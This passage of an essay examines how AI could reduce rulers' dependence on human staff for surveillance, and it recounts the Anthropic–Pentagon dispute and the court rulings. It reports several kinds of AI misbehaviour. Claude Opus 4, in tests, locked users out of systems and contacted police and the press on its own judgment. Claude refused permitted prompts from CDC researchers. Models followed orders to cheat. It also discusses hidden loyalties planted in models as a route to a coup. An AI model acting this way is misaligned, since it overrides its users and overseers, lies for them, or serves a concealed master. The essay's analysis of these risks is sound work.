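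Analysts can also stay in their jobs without exercising much judgement. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each man before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the army still needed its analysts to approve strikes and stay silent about the system, but it hardly relied on their judgement.

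A ruler with AI surveillance needs less from the people being watched than a slaveholder did, since they only have to behave normally. Governments can also force people to cooperate. In 2017 the authorities in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, ordered residents of one district to install an app that scanned their phones for forbidden files. A person who refuses alone stands out, but mass refusal is much harder to deal with. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters pulled down "smart" lampposts that they suspected of containing facial recognition, which the government denied. Many also bought train tickets with cash so that their travel cards would not record the journey.

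### What insiders have leaked

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked on the US National Security Agency's computer systems in Hawaii, gave journalists many secret documents. The first article showed that a secret court had ordered the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Judges had approved such orders since 2006, and the government had kept the details secret for about seven years. Congress ended that programme in 2015, but most of the agency's other surveillance continued.

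Two months after the first article, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said he planned to cut about 90 percent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate their work, so that fewer people could reach secret data. It is unclear how much of the plan the agency carried out. His response to the leak matches the approach implied by the table above.

Israel's Unit 8200 has faced both refusals and leaks. In 2014, 43 of its reservists signed a public letter refusing to take part in operations against Palestinians. They wrote that the unit's information harmed innocent people and helped Israel to recruit collaborators. The unit carried on. In 2025, insiders helped reporters to expose its bulk recording of calls, which led its supplier Microsoft to cut it off from some services. The leak did more immediate damage than the refusals because the unit found those services harder to replace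 than the reservists' labour.

Insiders leak for different reasons, as informants did. Joshua Schulte, a programmer at the Central Intelligence Agency, gave its hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in 2017. Prosecutors said he was angry with his managers. A judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024. In February 2024, somebody posted hundreds of files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking and surveillance services to the police. The files included employees' complaints about low pay, but nobody has publicly established who posted the files.

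These cases show that careful vetting and long prison sentences do not prevent every leak. They are little help in estimating how often leaks happen, because nobody outside an agency can count the staff who saw something troubling and kept quiet. The leaks also came late, since Snowden exposed a programme that had been running for years, while informants usually reported a plot before the rising.

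### Whether AI could replace the staff too

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could free a ruler from nearly all his human helpers. They point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders they think are illegal or doomed to fail. A small group cannot seize power unless enough of these people cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, that check would disappear.

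The report identifies three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model that the government and the army later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than everyone else. The report is mainly about coups, but the first two dangers apply directly to surveillance. A government that wants 5,000 loyal analysts has to find 5,000 people, but if it can train one loyal model, it can run 5,000 copies, none of which will have relatives among the suspects or friends at a newspaper.

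Some experimental evidence suggests that software will obey orders that people would refuse. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues had people and language models report dice rolls or income on someone else's behalf. When told outright to cheat for money, the models complied much more often than the people did. Specific prohibitions in the models' instructions reduced the cheating. The lies were small, little money was at stake, and the models are now old, so the study is only weak evidence of how a newer model would respond to an order to list a ruler's opponents.

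Other writers think the ruler's main problem is holding an organisation together, which AI does not solve. Gene Sharp, who studied nonviolent resistance, argued in 1973 that rulers get all their power from the people who obey them. Pei's argument that China's surveillance depends on the party's reach supports this view. East Germany's collapse is also good evidence for it. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had known that a march was coming, and thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but the government lacked people willing to start shooting or to order others to, and the commanders let the crowd pass.

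Davidson and his co-authors could accept all of this as a description of the past. They are writing about AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, cyber attack and weapons design, and they expect such systems eventually to control military robots. So the disagreement is about whether machines can take over arrests and violence as well as analysis. Today's evidence covers only the analysis, and people still have to arrest the suspects a model identifies.

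Reducing the staff would also change which employees the ruler has to fear. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which gives a ruler good reason to want fewer insiders. But if 50 engineers run a system that used to need 5,000 analysts, each engineer could do far more harm by changing it than any analyst could have done by resigning. Few people would be left to tell the ruler if the software was making mistakes or following instructions that somebody else had hidden in it. He could have a second AI system check the first, but that would help only if different engineers built it.

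Automation will probably reduce a ruler's need for analysts and administrators well before it reduces his need for police. In the meantime he would depend on fewer people, and each would matter more.

### Software that reports or refuses

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that companies and governments design AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. The software would then provide some of the check that human helpers provide. Models sometimes refuse, and in tests some have gone further. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published a safety report on Claude Opus 4. The company's testers had put the model in invented workplaces where its users were doing something seriously wrong, given it tools such as email, and told it to act boldly. The model frequently locked users out of systems or wrote to the police and the press. In one test it emailed American regulators about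 faked results in a drug trial. Anthropic warned that a model could do this based on incomplete or misleading information.

The test required an unusual combination of tools and instructions, so it does not show that Claude would report an ordinary user. A model that reports serious crimes to the police would also be useful to a government that treats organising a protest as a serious crime.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) that an AI system has two masters, the producer that made it and the user it serves. The producer can inspect and change the system's internal workings, while the user can only adjust its outward behaviour. They treat reports on users as exceptions to a duty of confidentiality, like a doctor's, and want very strong privacy protection in the home. One of their examples is a smart speaker that overhears people planning a terrorist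 attack. They use "whistleblowing" only for reports about the producer.

They also propose rules for such reports. The system must have had authorised access to the information, its claim must be serious, and reliable evidence must not contradict it. The system first reports to the producer's compliance office, but can go to an independent auditor or a regulator if that office fails to act or the matter is urgent. The receiving institution replaces the reporting system's identity with a pseudonym and opens an investigation.

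These rules would guard against some false reports, and the requirement to check the evidence is stricter than anything the Charleston court applied in July 1822. They would do little against a ruler who controls every office on the list. Suppose a model reading intercepted calls finds that the head of the security service is using the calls against his rivals. The compliance office works for him, and so may the auditor and the regulator. If he owns the model, he can have his engineers retrain it. A model's refusals are a bigger obstacle for a ruler who has to rent it from a company he does not control.

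### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Technology companies had limited police use of their products before Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily not sell theirs to American police. Police could still buy it from smaller firms such as Clearview AI. Anthropic's dispute was a harder test of such limits because Claude was more difficult to replace. According to Fortune (2026), it was the only large language model the Pentagon allowed on its classified networks in February 2026.

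Most of the undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or change or shut down a model it had delivered. The ban therefore worked only if the Pentagon followed it.

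In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), also told an appeals court how broadly the department collects data and described the dangers of applying AI to it. If they and Amodei are right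 about the law, the department could obey it and still carry out the kind of surveillance that worried Anthropic.

At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

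Hegseth was therefore partly right about the other vendors, but he allowed six months for removing Claude. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract. By about mid-April, according to news reports that the judge cites, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. A government can replace such a supplier, but it loses time and may soon want the supplier's next product.

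Suppliers also depend on their own staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers competed with Anthropic for the Pentagon's business, so the brief is some evidence that a government that switches suppliers may meet the same objections from the new supplier's staff.

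### How the courts have ruled

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California, the district judge ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or maliciously tamper with a system. She saw no evidence of such a risk, and accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

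On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that the Pentagon needed only a reasonable fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. The judges in the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that this law does not require bad motives. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

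The two courts weighed similar evidence differently. Claude had refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court based its concern that Claude might fail during a military operation partly on these refusals. Both readings are reasonable. Anthropic could not enforce its contract once it had delivered a model, but any refusals it had trained into Claude would remain in the delivered model. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, which should catch many of these refusals but might miss one that appears only in a situation nobody thought to test.

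The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

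Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the California ruling but thought it did not solve the main problem. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he argues that Congress has left Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies". The dispute supports his argument. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance rested on a contract it could not enforce, and the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. If the appeals court's ruling stands, companies that want the Pentagon's business will also have a reason not to build models that might refuse.
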